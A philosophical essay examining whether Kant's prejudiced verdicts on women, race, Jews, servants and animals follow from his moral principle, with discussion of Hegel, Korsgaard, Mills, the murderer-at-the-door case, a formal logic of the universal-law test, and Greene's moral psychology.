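|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex between men is a crime against nature | The sexual drive exists to preserve the species | Natural purpose | Bentham | No |
| Wives must obey, and no woman may vote | Men are naturally superior and women naturally dependent | Supposed fact (scope, on Mills's reading) | Hippel | No |
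| Servants may not vote | People under private orders are not their own masters | Institution: domestic service | The French constitution of 1793 | He reworded the criterion but kept the verdict |
| A mother who kills her illegitimate newborn must die | Only death matches murder | A principle of punishment | Beccaria | Perhaps: his earlier notes are closer to the plea for lenience |
| Africans and Native Americans serve only as slaves, and Europeans should rule them | These races cannot govern themselves | Supposed fact and natural purpose (scope, on Mills's reading) | Herder and Forster | He rejected colonial conquest by 1795, but scholars disagree about the ranking |
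| Judaism is not a religion and should die out | Jewish law demands only outward obedience | Supposed historical fact | Mendelssohn | No: he had called it a religion in 1790 |

In most of these cases, Kant holds one group to a standard and excuses a similar group from it. He condemns two men for sex that cannot produce a child, but not an infertile couple. He counts a man who sells wigs as independent, but not a widow who does the same. He treats Jewish statutes as proof that Judaism is not a religion, but thinks Christian statutes can lead people to moral faith. This is close to the fault he found in the lying borrower, except that Kant makes exceptions for whole groups rather than for himself.

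### Replacing the premises

For every row, replacing the false or doubtful premise while keeping the principle shows whether the verdict still follows. It also helps to ask whether the verdict would follow if Kant's premise were true.

Kant's condemnation of sex between men fails with or without his claim about procreation. Without it, the humanity formula gives no reason to single out two men, and with it, Kant would have to condemn celibates too. His worry that people can use each other in sex, even when both agree to it, still stands.

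The exclusion of women depends much more on the premise. If women had been as unable as small children to manage their own affairs, Kant's theory would have allowed guardians to act for them, and it would be hard to call this unjust. So a large part of Kant's case rested on a claim he could have checked by looking at the women around him. Without that claim, the husband's right to command his wife and the ban on women voting lose their support.

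For servants, the thing to replace is an institution, open voting. A footman lived in his master's house, and when voting was open, his master could see how he voted. Britain introduced the secret ballot in 1872. An employer who can't find out how his footman voted can't punish him for it, which removes the most plausible reason for excluding the footman. Kant's concern about votes cast under pressure still makes sense, but it now supports protecting dependent voters instead of excluding them.

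The infanticide case differs because correcting Kant's view of women would not remove the death sentence. If society attached no shame to unmarried mothers, the mother would lose her excuse, and the case for executing her would be stronger. The sentence is harsh because Kant holds that punishment must match the crime. He calls the law of punishment a categorical imperative (6:331), but he does not use the universal-law test to show that only death can match murder. A Kantian could therefore reject executions and still hold that punishment must be deserved and proportionate, but this would mean revising one of Kant's principles, though not the supreme one.

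Basevich reads Kant's ranking of the races as part of his account of how justice comes about in history. In that account, Kant assumed that certain races had failed to develop their innate capacity to make laws. Without that assumption, the argument for European rule fails. But slavery would be wrong even if the assumption were true, because the humanity formula protects people whatever their talents. This partly answers Ramsauer's worry that correcting Kant's facts would make equality depend on research into people's abilities. The case against slavery does not depend on such research, although the case for equal political power may, if one accepts Kant's view that people must be fit to exercise it.

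Kant's claim that Judaism is not a religion fails once we correct his history to include Mendelssohn and the prophets. His milder criticism, that rituals have no worth of their own, survives because it applies to a Catholic fast as much as to the Jewish dietary laws. Someone who keeps those laws because God gave them to his people will reject this criticism, and better history won't settle that disagreement.

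### Animals

Kant's view of animals is also controversial, but it follows much more directly from his principle. He holds that we owe them nothing directly. In the *Groundwork*, he says that beings without reason have only relative worth, as means, and are therefore called things (4:428). In the Doctrine of Virtue, he adds that we can have a duty only to a being whose will can bind ours, and that humans are the only such beings we know of (6:442). He thinks people who believe they owe something to a horse mistake a duty *regarding* the horse for a duty *to* it.

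Kant still holds that we have a duty not to be cruel to animals, but he counts it as a duty to ourselves. Cruelty, he argues, dulls our sympathy with their suffering and so weakens a disposition that helps us behave well towards other people (6:443). He allows us to kill animals quickly and painlessly and to make them work within their strength, but he condemns agonising experiments done merely out of curiosity when there is another way to reach the same end. In his lectures he gives the example of a man who has his faithful old dog shot because it can no longer earn its keep. Kant says the man does not wrong the dog but damages the humanity in himself.

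Correcting Kant's factual premises would not improve his position on animals. His main premise is that animals cannot reason about moral principles, which is still a fair description. Apes solve problems and comfort one another, but as far as anyone knows, they do not ask whether everyone could act on their maxims. His other premise, that cruelty to animals makes people crueller to each other, is less certain, but replacing it would leave animals worse off. If slaughterhouse workers turned out to be as kind to their neighbours as anyone else, Kant would lose much of his reason for objecting to what happens to the animals.

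The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues in *Fellow Creatures* (2018) that a Kantian should nevertheless accept direct duties to animals. She thinks "end in itself" can mean either a lawmaker, whose reason helps determine what everyone must do, or a being whose good matters for its own sake. Only rational beings are ends in the first sense. When I come in from the cold, I treat my comfort as worth pursuing and expect other people to take it seriously. I think it matters because I am a creature for whom things can go well or badly, not because I can reason, and a cow is such a creature too. Korsgaard concludes that if I make a law protecting my own good on this ground, the law must also protect the cow's good, even though the cow had no part in making it.

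A more traditional Kantian will reply that my ends matter because I, a rational being, have chosen them, so nothing follows about the cow. Korsgaard defended such a view in her earlier work. Kant's treatment of infants partly supports her later position, because he counts a child as a person from birth (6:280), long before it can choose anything for a reason. But he could say that the child already has a capacity that it will use later. Korsgaard's conclusion is more attractive than Kant's, but she reaches it by changing the account of what gives a being moral standing. Kant's view of animals may be wrong, but it differs from his view of women because he could have reached it without contempt for animals, and a Kantian cannot reject it just by correcting factual errors.

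### Could Kant have known better?

Kant could not have read Bentham's essay, which Bentham kept to himself. But most of the other objections had reached him. Hippel was a friend, Forster addressed his question about slavery to Kant in print, and Kant had read both Mendelssohn and Beccaria.

The dissenters are easy to pick out now that most of us agree with them. Some of Kant's other contemporaries held worse views than his, such as Fichte on the Jews, and nobody in the 1790s could tell which of them later generations would admire. Kant could only weigh their reasons, but his own philosophy already accepted some of them.

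The clearest example is the Marquis de Condorcet (1743–1794), a French mathematician who became a politician during the Revolution. In 1781 he published an attack on slavery under the name of an invented Swiss pastor. He addressed the slaves as his brothers and told them nature had given them the same mind, reason and virtues as white people. He argued that the state would owe slaveholders no compensation for freeing their slaves, because no one can have a right to own a person. He later became a leading member of the Society of the Friends of the Blacks, which campaigned against the slave trade.

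In July 1790 Condorcet published a short essay, *On the Admission of Women to the Rights of Citizenship*. He argued that human beings have rights because they can feel, form moral ideas and reason about them, and that women can do all of this and so must have the same rights as men. In his view, either no human being has real rights or all have the same ones, and anyone who votes against another person's rights because of religion, colour or sex has given up his own.

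Condorcet then asked whether people applied the usual objections to men. Some said pregnancy made women unfit for public affairs, but nobody proposed taking the vote from men who had gout every winter. Some said no woman had made a great scientific discovery, but nobody limited citizenship to men of genius. He granted that women often seemed to reason differently from men, and attributed this to their education and the position society had given them. Kant had said something similar about guardians and their wards in 1784, but he held the difference against women, while Condorcet treated it as a result of their unjust treatment.

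Condorcet's starting point is very close to Kant's claim that everyone has an innate right to freedom by virtue of their humanity. Condorcet only has to refuse to make exceptions for women or Africans, so he needs no special theory of either. Someone appealing to reason could therefore reach the opposite conclusions to Kant's in the same years, and a reader of the *Groundwork* could have followed Condorcet's argument without rejecting anything in the book.

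Condorcet did not always insist on what his principles implied when it was unpopular. He wanted to end slavery gradually, over decades, which meant that many people he called his brothers would have died as slaves. The constitution he helped to draft for France in 1793 gave the vote only to men. Kant, however, went beyond failing to campaign for women's rights and published arguments against them.

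### What correction requires

David McCabe thought we could leave Kant's prejudices aside and concentrate on his moral theory. Kleingeld argues that this would preserve some of the prejudices' effects. Kant took it for granted that wives and servants would do the housework, so he never asked whether this division of labour was fair. She thinks this assumption influenced his ideas of what counts as work and where private life ends and public life begins.

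Suppose we removed women from Kant's list of passive citizens, who cannot vote, but still denied the vote to people who depend on another private person for their living. A parent who stays at home with the children and lives on a spouse's wages would then have no vote. That parent would usually be the mother, so the rule would still exclude many women even though it no longer mentioned them.

Correcting Kant's prejudices one at a time can also leave out people affected by several at once. Kleingeld points out that when Kant describes the races, he is describing their men. For example, he came to credit Native Americans with courage while still denying that women had it. The woman he describes in his *Anthropology*, meanwhile, has her own household. An enslaved woman in Jamaica fits neither description, and correcting each one separately would still leave her out of the theory.

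Kleingeld takes her model for a better repair from Kant's own work. On her reading, when he gave up the racial ranking, he also added cosmopolitan right to his theory. She accepts that he did not go far enough, and cites Peter Niesen's point that Kant never considered what Europeans owed to the peoples they had already wronged.

One objection to Kleingeld's argument is that the origin of an idea does not determine whether it is sound. Kant may have drawn the boundary of private life with an obedient wife in mind, but a boundary that keeps the state out of people's homes can also protect two men who live together. Most of Kleingeld's examples come from Kant's political theory and give no reason to rewrite the humanity formula. Her argument still holds if we take it as advice to examine each part of the theory before reusing it, but it would not justify assuming that every part is tainted.

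Charles Mills wanted a more thorough reconstruction, which he called Black Radical Kantianism. He thought Kant's own principles applied fully only to white men, but he found the principle of equal respect attractive once it covered everyone. He criticized later Kantians for simply extending the principle to everyone and then reasoning as if people already treated each other as equals. Mills instead asked what the principle requires in a society that has long denied respect to some of its members.

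Mills argued that for people whose society has taught them that they are inferior, the duty to respect oneself means rejecting that lesson and learning the history behind it. He read the civil rights placard "I AM A MAN" as a demand of this kind. White people have a different task, because their self-respect may depend, without their noticing, on looking down on others. A "colour-blind" version of the duty would treat both groups as if they had the same past.

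In politics, Mills contrasted the *Rechtsstaat*, a state under just laws, with the *Rassenstaat*, or racial state, which he thought the United States had been. He applied Kant's ban on using people merely as means to the whole economy as well as to individuals. Slavery and later discrimination left black households with far less wealth than white ones, so he held that white Americans still benefit from past exploitation and are in that sense still using black Americans. He concluded that Kantians should support corrective measures such as affirmative action and reparations. Kant did not think justice was about distributing benefits and burdens, so Mills also borrowed from John Rawls, the American philosopher of justice, and admitted taking liberties with both.

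*The Category of Moral Personhood* discusses the philosopher Tommie Shelby's criticism that Mills describes racial domination forcefully but offers no positive principles of his own for condemning it or responding to it. The paper replies that the moral equality of persons is such a principle. This principle provides a basis for condemning domination but is less helpful for deciding how to respond, because people who agree that everyone is equal still disagree about reparations.

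Mills's argument about using people also has a gap. The humanity formula is about how someone acts, and a person can benefit from an old injustice without using anyone. A white child who inherits a house has not treated anybody as a means. Mills needs a further principle about what the beneficiaries of injustice owe. Kant's theory of property may supply part of one, since Mills notes that Kant thought it absurd that a wrong could become a right merely by lasting long enough.

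Huseyinzadegan (2022), a sympathetic reader, makes a more radical criticism in *Charles Mills’ ‘Black Radical Kantianism’ as a Plot Twist for Kant Studies*. She praises Mills for refusing to separate Kant's moral theory from his writings on history, geography and race, but doubts that anyone can turn the theory against racism. She once hoped that an honest account of those writings would make this possible, but now thinks that Kant's political ideals depend on a story of European progress and a ranking of human beings. She quotes Mensch on Kant's example of the lazy islanders in the *Groundwork* as evidence that the problem reaches his best works.

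The islanders are a weak example because Kant's argument does not depend on them. Huseyinzadegan is more persuasive about Kant's philosophy of history, in which he expected Europe to give laws to the other continents. Her criticism would extend to the humanity formula only if she showed that the formula requires the ranking as a premise, and the argument against slavery uses the formula without that premise.

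Basevich, in *What is a Black Radical Kantianism without Du Bois?*, instead finds fault with Kant's account of public law. She argues that it is incomplete because he overlooked how citizens refine an ideal when they adopt it in their own circumstances. Her example comes from the black American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who wrote about Reconstruction, the period after the American Civil War. He used "abolition democracy" for the view that ending slavery required giving the freed people land, schools and the vote as well as releasing them from their owners. Kant had not worked out what it would take to secure the innate right to freedom for someone who had just left a plantation with nothing.

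## Does the universal-law test borrow its content from custom?

Replacing Kant's false premises helps only if the remaining principle can yield duties by itself. Many critics argue that it cannot, because the universal-law test is purely formal and its content has to come from elsewhere. They say Kant took that content from the morality he grew up with. If they are right, we cannot explain his prejudiced conclusions as misapplications of a sound test, because the test alone yields no conclusions.

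### Hegel and the deposit

In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant gives an example that he thought anyone could follow. A man has made it his maxim to increase his wealth by every safe means. Someone left money with him for safekeeping and died without leaving a record of it. Kant asks whether the man could will a law that allows everyone to deny a deposit nobody can prove. He answers that such a law would destroy itself, because people would stop making deposits (5:27).

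Georg Wilhelm Friedrich Hegel (1770–1831), the leading German philosopher of the next generation, argued in *On the Scientific Ways of Treating Natural Law* (1803) that a world without deposits involves no contradiction. Keeping the money contradicts the institution of property, but the test doesn't establish that there must be property. Under the test, we must treat property as property if it exists, and nobody may claim any if it doesn't. The question is which of these societies to have, and Hegel says that someone must settle this before pure reason can begin. Kant had joked that asking logic for a general test of truth is like one man milking a billy-goat while another holds a sieve underneath. Hegel turns the joke against him, since he thinks that asking pure reason for a list of duties is equally hopeless.

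In *Philosophy of Right* (1821), Hegel says that Kant's standpoint reduces morality to "an empty formalism". He argues that a thief contradicts himself only if we have already accepted that property should exist, because "a contradiction must be a contradiction of something". Without such an assumption, he says, one could use the test to justify any wrong.

Hegel thought that the test also rejects good maxims. Suppose that everyone helped the poor. Either nobody would be poor, or everybody would be poor and nobody could help, so the maxim would abolish the condition it depends on. This objection is weaker, because a woman who gives to the poor wants them to stop being poor, and a law that ended poverty would give her what she wants.

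Considering the agent's purpose also answers Hegel's question about the deposit. In *The Right to Lie*, Korsgaard (1986) reads Kant's contradiction as a practical one, meaning that a maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone used it for that purpose. The man with the deposit wants to get richer by keeping money that someone trusted him with. If everyone did this, nobody would trust him with any, so the law would conflict with his plan even if a world without deposits were perfectly good.

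This is a good reply to someone who wants to profit from an institution, but not to someone who wants to abolish it. A revolutionary who denies having received deposits in order to bring down private property can will that everyone do the same. To show that he is wrong, Kant needs an argument that there should be property. He has one in the Doctrine of Right, where he argues from freedom that it must be possible to own things (6:246), but he does not get it by testing a maxim. The test also protects trust in bad institutions. If a man takes advance payment for slaves he never means to deliver, his maxim fails for the same reason as the lying borrower's. Kant needs the humanity formula to explain why the slave trade itself is wrong.

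Violence is harder still for Korsgaard's reading, because killing does not depend on anyone's trust. In *Korsgaard on Griffith and Williams*, she considers someone who murders wicked old women to stop them from doing harm. The murders would still stop the women however many people did the same. She reports the reply that the murderer's broader purpose is to make people happier, which a general freedom to murder would presumably defeat. That may be true of him, but we seem to be adjusting the maxim until it fails.

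John Stuart Mill made a different complaint in *Utilitarianism* (1861), writing that Kant fails "almost grotesquely" to show any contradiction in everyone's adopting outrageously immoral rules, and shows only that nobody would choose the consequences. This fairly describes Kant's argument about the rich man who helps nobody, since that man could live under a law of indifference but might come to regret it. It does not fit the false promise, because the lie would not work if everyone told it, whether or not the liar minded living in such a world. Later in the book, Mill suggests that Kant's principle makes sense only if it tells us to follow rules that all rational beings could adopt to their collective benefit. That reading would give the test some content, but it would also make Kant a utilitarian.

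### Borrowed commands and borrowed duties

Arthur Schopenhauer argued in a prize essay of 1839 that Kant had borrowed the idea of a moral "ought" from the Ten Commandments. An ought, he claimed, makes sense only where someone threatens a punishment or promises a reward, so an unconditional ought is a contradiction. He noted that Kant's example of a moral law, "thou shalt not lie", keeps the old-fashioned German of the Bible. Kant then brings God back at the end of his system to join virtue with happiness, and Schopenhauer compares him to a man who spends a whole evening at a masked ball courting a stranger who turns out to be his wife.

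Schopenhauer is probably right about where the language came from. But people also say that we ought to believe what the evidence supports, without imagining that anyone will punish us if we don't. His objection is also about the form of Kant's morality. A philosopher could borrow the form of commands from the Bible and still work out by reason what to command.

Alasdair MacIntyre, a Scottish philosopher, made the charge about the duties themselves. In *After Virtue* (1981), he argues that Kant never doubted the rules his Lutheran parents had taught him, and looked for a rational test that those rules would pass. MacIntyre observes that Kant, the sceptic David Hume and the Danish Christian thinker Søren Kierkegaard disagreed completely about what morality rests on, yet defended much the same morality, including promise-keeping and the conventional family. The likeliest explanation, he thinks,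 is that they had all inherited it. (Nietzsche had already accused moral philosophers in general of justifying whatever morality they found around them.)

MacIntyre adds that trivial and immoral maxims pass Kant's test just as easily as respectable ones. His examples include "Always eat mussels on Mondays in March", "Persecute all those who hold false religious beliefs" and a maxim of keeping all one's promises except one. These examples are weaker objections than they seem. Everyone could eat mussels on those Mondays, but everyone could also refuse, so the test correctly treats eating them as optional. A persecutor can only target beliefs that he takes to be false. If everyone did that, other people would persecute him, and his own church might lose. If everyone allowed themselves one broken promise, they would save it for when the most was at stake, so nobody could safely make a large loan.

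These answers succeed by rewording the maxims before testing them. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe had pointed out in 1958 that any act has many true descriptions, and that Kant's test is useless until we know which of them belongs in the maxim. She thought Kant's convictions about lying were so strict that it never occurred to him to describe a lie as anything but a lie.

### The murderer's question

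In 1796 Benjamin Constant, a French politician and writer, wrote in a pamphlet that an unconditional duty to tell the truth would make society impossible. He mentioned a "German philosopher" who thought it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who is pursuing our friend and asks whether the friend is hiding in our house. Wood (2012), in *On a supposed right to lie from philanthropy*, explains that a German translation appeared the next year with a note identifying the philosopher as Kant. Kant accepted the attribution, although he had not defended this view in print.

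Constant argued that we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others. Kant replied in a short 1797 essay, *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*, that truth is not a possession we can grant to one person and refuse to another. He held that the householder must tell the truth even if he cannot avoid answering yes or no. Kant admitted that a lie would not wrong the murderer, who has no right to force an answer. But he thought it would wrong humanity in general, because a liar does what he can to undermine trust in what people say, and all contracts depend on that trust.

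Kant also holds the liar responsible for whatever happens next. Suppose the householder says that his friend is out, and the friend really has slipped out unnoticed. If the murderer then meets the friend in the street and kills him, the householder may have to answer for the death. Had the householder told the truth as he knew it, the neighbours might have caught the murderer while he was searching the house. This is a bad argument, because the lie could just as easily save the friend, and Kant treats the two risks differently. He blames the speaker when a lie leads to a death but calls it an accident when the truth does.

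The argument about trust is more serious because it resembles the universal-law test, but its result depends on the maxim, as these four versions show.

| Maxim | What would happen if everyone acted on it | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| I will lie whenever it suits me | People would stop believing each other, so lies would stop working | Forbidden |
| I will lie to a murderer who has told me his plan, to save his victim | Murderers would expect the lie and ignore the answer | Forbidden |
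| I will lie to a murderer who is hiding his plan, to save his victim | He would think I did not know who he was, and would still believe me | Permitted |
| I will lie to a lender in a green hat on the first of May, to get his money | Almost nobody would ever be in this position, so lenders would go on trusting people | Permitted |

In Korsgaard's version, the murderer is disguised, because she assumes that a murderer who hopes to learn something by asking questions will not say why he is asking. Even if we announced publicly that we always lie to murderers, he would still believe our lie, because he thinks we do not know he is a murderer. She concludes that the universal-law test permits this lie.

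Korsgaard's argument that the universal-law test permits lying to the murderer no longer applies if he states his purpose openly, and she thinks the householder should then refuse to answer. *Korsgaard's "Inquiring Murderer" problem* (2010) gives the example of a Nazi who asks whether the man at the upstairs window is a Jew. The Nazi has no need to hide his purpose, so the test seems to forbid lying to him, though most people think we must lie. Korsgaard can answer that he is extorting a reply by force, and she allows lies in that situation. But she bases this permission on a right to self-defense, which she does not derive from the universal-law test. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* argues that the test forbids lying even to a murderer who hides his purpose.

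The victim is in the same danger whether or not the murderer has explained himself, so it is a serious defect if the permission to save the victim depends on this detail. The lender in the green hat is a worse problem, because anyone could get a fraud past the test by adding enough irrelevant details.

Korsgaard finds that the humanity formula, unlike the universal-law test, forbids all of these lies. She argues, as Kant did about the lender, that nobody can agree to a deception while being deceived by it. If I see through your false promise but give you the money anyway, I am making you a gift and only pretending to accept your promise. The murderer cannot agree to the householder's lie either, and he is still a person despite his wickedness. Kant thought that his formulas expressed a single law, but on Korsgaard's analysis they give different results in his most notorious example.

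Korsgaard proposes to use the humanity and universal-law formulas at two levels. The humanity formula describes how we should normally live with other people. We may depart from it when following it would make us tools of evil, but even then we may do only what everyone else in our position could also do. She compares this with Kant's laws of war, which aim at peace without requiring a country to let its enemies overrun it. She also cites his lectures from the 1770s, where he calls a lie told to a malicious questioner "a weapon of defense". On her view, the householder has good reasons to lie, since he should help his friend and should not let a murderer exploit his honesty.

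Korsgaard accepts an awkward consequence of her account. The lie is permissible because the murderer is deceitful, not because his purpose is evil, so we may also lie to a philanthropist who pretends to be taking a survey while he looks for deserving people to give money to. She thinks it would be better to tell him that we have seen through him. Even so, her theory improves considerably on Kant's, because it explains why honesty matters so much without requiring anyone to hand over a friend.

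### Was the ban on lying a custom?

Kant's verdict that one may not lie even to a murderer was uncommon among his contemporaries, which suggests that he was not merely repeating the morality around him. Timmermann (2025), in the *Introduction* to a book about the essay, reports that most Enlightenment thinkers allowed lies in emergencies. Samuel Johnson, the English writer, discussed almost the same case and said that one may mislead the murderer, because one has a prior obligation not to betray a man to him. Adolph Knigge, who wrote a famous German book on how to deal with people, was one of the few who agreed with Kant that no lie is ever necessary.

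The absolute ban on lying did have a long religious history. More than thirteen hundred years before Kant, Augustine praised a bishop named Firmus who had hidden a man from the emperor's officers. Firmus told them that he could neither lie nor betray the man, and kept to this under torture. The example gives Kant only limited support, because Kant's householder, unlike Firmus, cannot refuse to answer.

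Some scholars trace Kant's strictness to his childhood. H. J. Paton thought that Kant wrote the essay "in a bad temper in his old age" and fell back on what he had learned as a boy. Sissela Bok pointed to his family's Pietism, a strict and devout form of Lutheranism. This is possible, but it fits poorly with his more lenient lectures of the 1770s, because his upbringing would have had to regain its influence decades later. Wood suggests instead that Kant exaggerated for the good of his readers. Timmermann replies that Kant would then have been lying to them about the ethics of lying.

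Kant's position on lying therefore more plausibly comes from his principle than his verdicts on women or race do. If Korsgaard is right, the humanity formula forbids the lie, at least as an ideal, and Kant would have reached a more humane answer by following educated opinion. This also counts against MacIntyre, because a philosopher who only wanted to justify the accepted rules would have had no reason to make this one stricter than most of his contemporaries did.

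Custom plays a part in Korsgaard's version of the case. She observes that "in our culture" people rarely ask questions without giving some account of themselves, unless they want to know the time or the way. A householder who refuses to answer therefore arouses suspicion. If people regularly asked each other questions without explanation, refusals would be normal too, and he could protect his friend by keeping quiet. Custom here determines what a refusal will reveal, which any moral theory would have to take into account, but it does not determine whether lying is wrong.

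Kant's definition of a lie is more open to suspicion. He agreed with Constant that we sometimes need "middle principles" to apply a general principle to real cases, but insisted that they may only specify how it applies, never make exceptions to it. Yet the same rule can look like a specification or an exception, depending on how we describe the act. Kant did not think that an executioner makes an exception to the ban on murder, because he described execution as punishment. He could have treated lying the same way, since the jurists of his time counted a false statement as a lie only if it harmed another person. In the essay, he rejects their definition because, he argues, every lie harms humanity, but a lie to a murderer would hardly make anyone doubt an honest neighbour.

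### Choosing the maxim

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill offers a way to choose between descriptions. She argues that a maxim is the underlying principle that guides a person's more specific choices. A host who makes coffee for a new visitor is trying to make him feel welcome, and would have made tea if the coffee had run out, so coffee is not part of the maxim. Similarly, the man who cheats a lender who wears a green hat would have cheated a bareheaded one, so we can leave out the hat. We can find this out without consulting custom, by asking what he would have done if the details had been different.

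O'Neill's method works well against people who try to cheat the test, but less well against people who sincerely misdescribe what they are doing. A husband who overrules his wife may honestly believe that his principle is to manage their household well. Everyone could act on that principle, and it is roughly how Kant described the husband's authority.

Wood largely gives up on the universal-law test as a source of particular duties. An example that Kantians themselves discuss shows a reason to do so. A man plays tennis on Sunday mornings because everyone else is at church and the courts are empty. If everyone did this, the courts would be full and his plan would fail, but he does nothing wrong. Wood relies instead on the humanity formula, as Kant did for nearly all the ethical duties in the *Metaphysics of Morals*. Hegel's objection does not apply to this formula in the same way, because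 the formula begins with a claim about what has value.

The humanity formula needs a different kind of help, because applying it requires knowing which acts express respect for a person. Wood accepts that this takes further premises about what acts mean. Some of these meanings are conventional. A man shows respect by taking off his hat in a church and by covering his head in a synagogue. Kant's claim that a person who sells a tooth turns himself into a thing is also such a premise, though he presented it as if it came from reason. Freyenhagen (2011), in *Empty, Useless, and Dangerous?*, compares Kantians and Hegelians to heavyweight boxers, neither of whom can land the knock-out blow. Wood's reply suggests why the dispute continues. Putting more content into the principle helps Kantians answer Hegel, but they then have to do more to defend their interpretation of that content.

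The American philosopher Barbara Herman concedes more to the critics. She argues that nobody could use Kant's test without already knowing which features of a situation call for moral thought. She calls this knowledge "rules of moral salience" and says that we acquire it through moral education. A person who has learned these rules knows that she needs a justification before she deceives or hits someone, but not before she sits on his left. The rules do not settle what is right, but without them she would not know what to put into her maxims or when to test them.

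On this view, upbringing determines what gets tested, even if it does not determine the result. Herman still leaves room to criticise a community's rules, because in her account they have to express an understanding of persons as ends in themselves, and rules that leave some people out fail to do that. This standard is reasonable, but somebody has to notice the omission before they can criticise it, and people who learned the same rules will tend to miss the same omissions.

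Herman's account fits some of Kant's omissions well, such as his silence about whether the division of housework is fair and about the father's share of blame for an infanticide. Kant could have tested a maxim of leaving all the unpleasant work to someone else, but nothing in his education had taught him to see housework as a moral question. Herman's account does not explain everything, because Kant did ask whether a husband's right to command conflicts with the equality of the spouses, and still gave the wrong answer.

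### A logic for the universal-law test

If upbringing supplies the descriptions, writing out the whole procedure might show exactly what it needs. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) does this in a formal logic, with the aim of eventually building machines that can reason about morality. Olson objects to systems that start from a list of moral rules such as "do not harm", because without further exceptions they would forbid a surgeon to cut into a willing patient. Instead of such rules, Olson's logic contains Kant's test, some principles about rational agents and causes, and whatever facts the user enters about the world.

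In this logic, a maxim consists of an action and a purpose. The procedure turns the maxim into a law under which everyone who has that purpose performs that kind of action. We then suppose that the agent wills both the maxim and the law, and check for a contradiction. If she must will both that her action achieves her purpose and that it doesn't, the maxim is impermissible. Olson proves in this way that one may not make a false promise to get travel money, or murder a rival candidate to get a secure job. A similar proof shows that one may not gain leisure by never helping anyone. The contradiction there is that the agent must be alive to will anything, but could not have stayed alive without help.

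The proofs need no moral rules as premises, which is an achievement, but they depend on how one states the facts. For the false promise, Olson assumes that people believe promises to repay only if nobody ever breaks one. This is false, since banks go on lending although some borrowers cheat. Olson recognises that promising survives occasional failures and hopes to add quantities such as "most" to the logic. The assumption also makes the universal law unnecessary. If one broken promise destroys all trust, the borrower's own lie defeats her plan, so the contradiction follows even if nobody else lies.

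The murder proof depends on how the killer's purpose is worded. She wants to hold the job securely, which she cannot do if another candidate murders her. If she only wanted to keep her rival from getting it, killing him would still work in a world where everyone did the same, so the proof would fail. The logic also produces an odd duty to help, in which the agent must help someone *in order to have leisure*, whereas Kant thought we should help people because their happiness matters.

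Olson explicitly assumes that someone has already described the action properly. A murder can also be accurately described as the destruction of a collection of cells, and a maxim worded that way might pass. Olson cites Herman and O'Neill on this problem and admits that choosing the right description probably still takes moral intuition. Olson also leaves circumstances out of maxims for now, because people could tailor them to get the answer they want, but the case of the murderer and his victim depends on its circumstances.

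The user also has to specify who counts as an agent. The logic's laws apply to "all agents", and the proofs would run the same way if the user had entered only white men. A user could also enter Kant's belief that women are unable to manage their own affairs. It would count as a fact like any other, because the logic can test only whether premises contradict each other, not whether they are true.

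## Do moral arguments follow feelings already held?

Olson's logic can show that a conclusion follows from certain premises, but it can't explain why someone accepted those premises. Friedrich Nietzsche offered an explanation in Kant's case. In section 193 of *The Gay Science* (1882), headed "Kant's Joke", he wrote that Kant set out to prove that ordinary people were right, in a way that would dumbfound them. Nietzsche added that Kant had defended popular prejudice against the scholars, but in books written for scholars.

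Kant could have accepted part of this criticism, since he started from common moral judgements, but he would have denied that they were prejudices. Nietzsche was accusing him of rationalisation, giving reasons for a conclusion reached in another way, usually by feeling. Nietzsche gave no evidence in the passage, but psychologists have since looked for some.

### Trolleys and brain scans

In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), the American psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene argues that typical deontological judgements, which rest on rules, rights and duties, come from quick, alarm-like emotional reactions. Deontological philosophers, of whom Kant is the most famous, then invent theories to justify those judgements. Greene thinks that the judgements of consequentialists such as Bentham, who judge acts only by their results, depend more on slow reasoning. He took his title from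 Nietzsche and used Kant's passage on masturbation as an epigraph.

Greene's main evidence comes from imaginary dilemmas in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, you can hit a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Most people say that you may. In the other, you are on a footbridge next to a large stranger and can stop the trolley only by pushing him in front of it. Most people say that you may not, although one person would again die to save five. Greene suggests that pushing a man to his death triggers an emotional reaction that hitting a switch does not, because our ancestors experienced violence at close quarters long before they had machines.

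To test this, Greene and his colleagues scanned the brains of nine people, then another nine, and later thirty-two more (Berker 2009, *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*). Each person read about sixty short dilemmas and pressed a button to say whether the proposed act was appropriate. Some dilemmas were "personal", meaning roughly that the agent directly causes someone serious bodily harm. Others were "impersonal", meaning moral but less direct, and the rest had nothing to do with morality. The personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion, and the impersonal ones produced more in areas associated with reasoning. People who approved of a personal harm took 6.8 seconds on average to answer, compared with 5.0 seconds for those who disapproved, and the extra time seemed to be spent overcoming a first reaction.

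The researchers also compared hard personal dilemmas with easy ones. In a hard one, villagers are hiding from soldiers who will kill them all if they hear a baby crying, and the baby's parent can silence it only by smothering it. People disagreed about this and took a long time to answer. Those who approved showed more activity in the reasoning areas. In an easy one, a teenage girl must decide whether to kill her unwanted newborn. Everyone quickly said it would be wrong.

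Greene gives a similar explanation of Kant's view that criminals deserve punishment whether or not it does any good. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov asked people about fining a company whose vaccine had killed a child. In one version the fine would lead to a safer vaccine, and in another the company would stop making a useful vaccine that nobody else could supply. Most people said the fine should be the same in both. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues found that the average outrage people felt at a company's conduct almost perfectly predicted the average punishment they wanted, with a correlation of 0.98.

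This matters because people often don't know that they are following their feelings. In a well-known experiment from 1977, shoppers chose among identical pairs of tights. They tended to prefer the ones on the right, but explained their choice by the knit or the sheerness. Greene imagines a friend, Alice, who praises some of the men she dates for their wit and dismisses others as dull, but who has liked every man over six foot four and nobody shorter. Once you notice this pattern, you can conclude that she is rationalising without refuting anything she said about wit. Greene points out that Kant's theory forbids masturbation because it uses a person as a means, and that Kant also found it disgusting.

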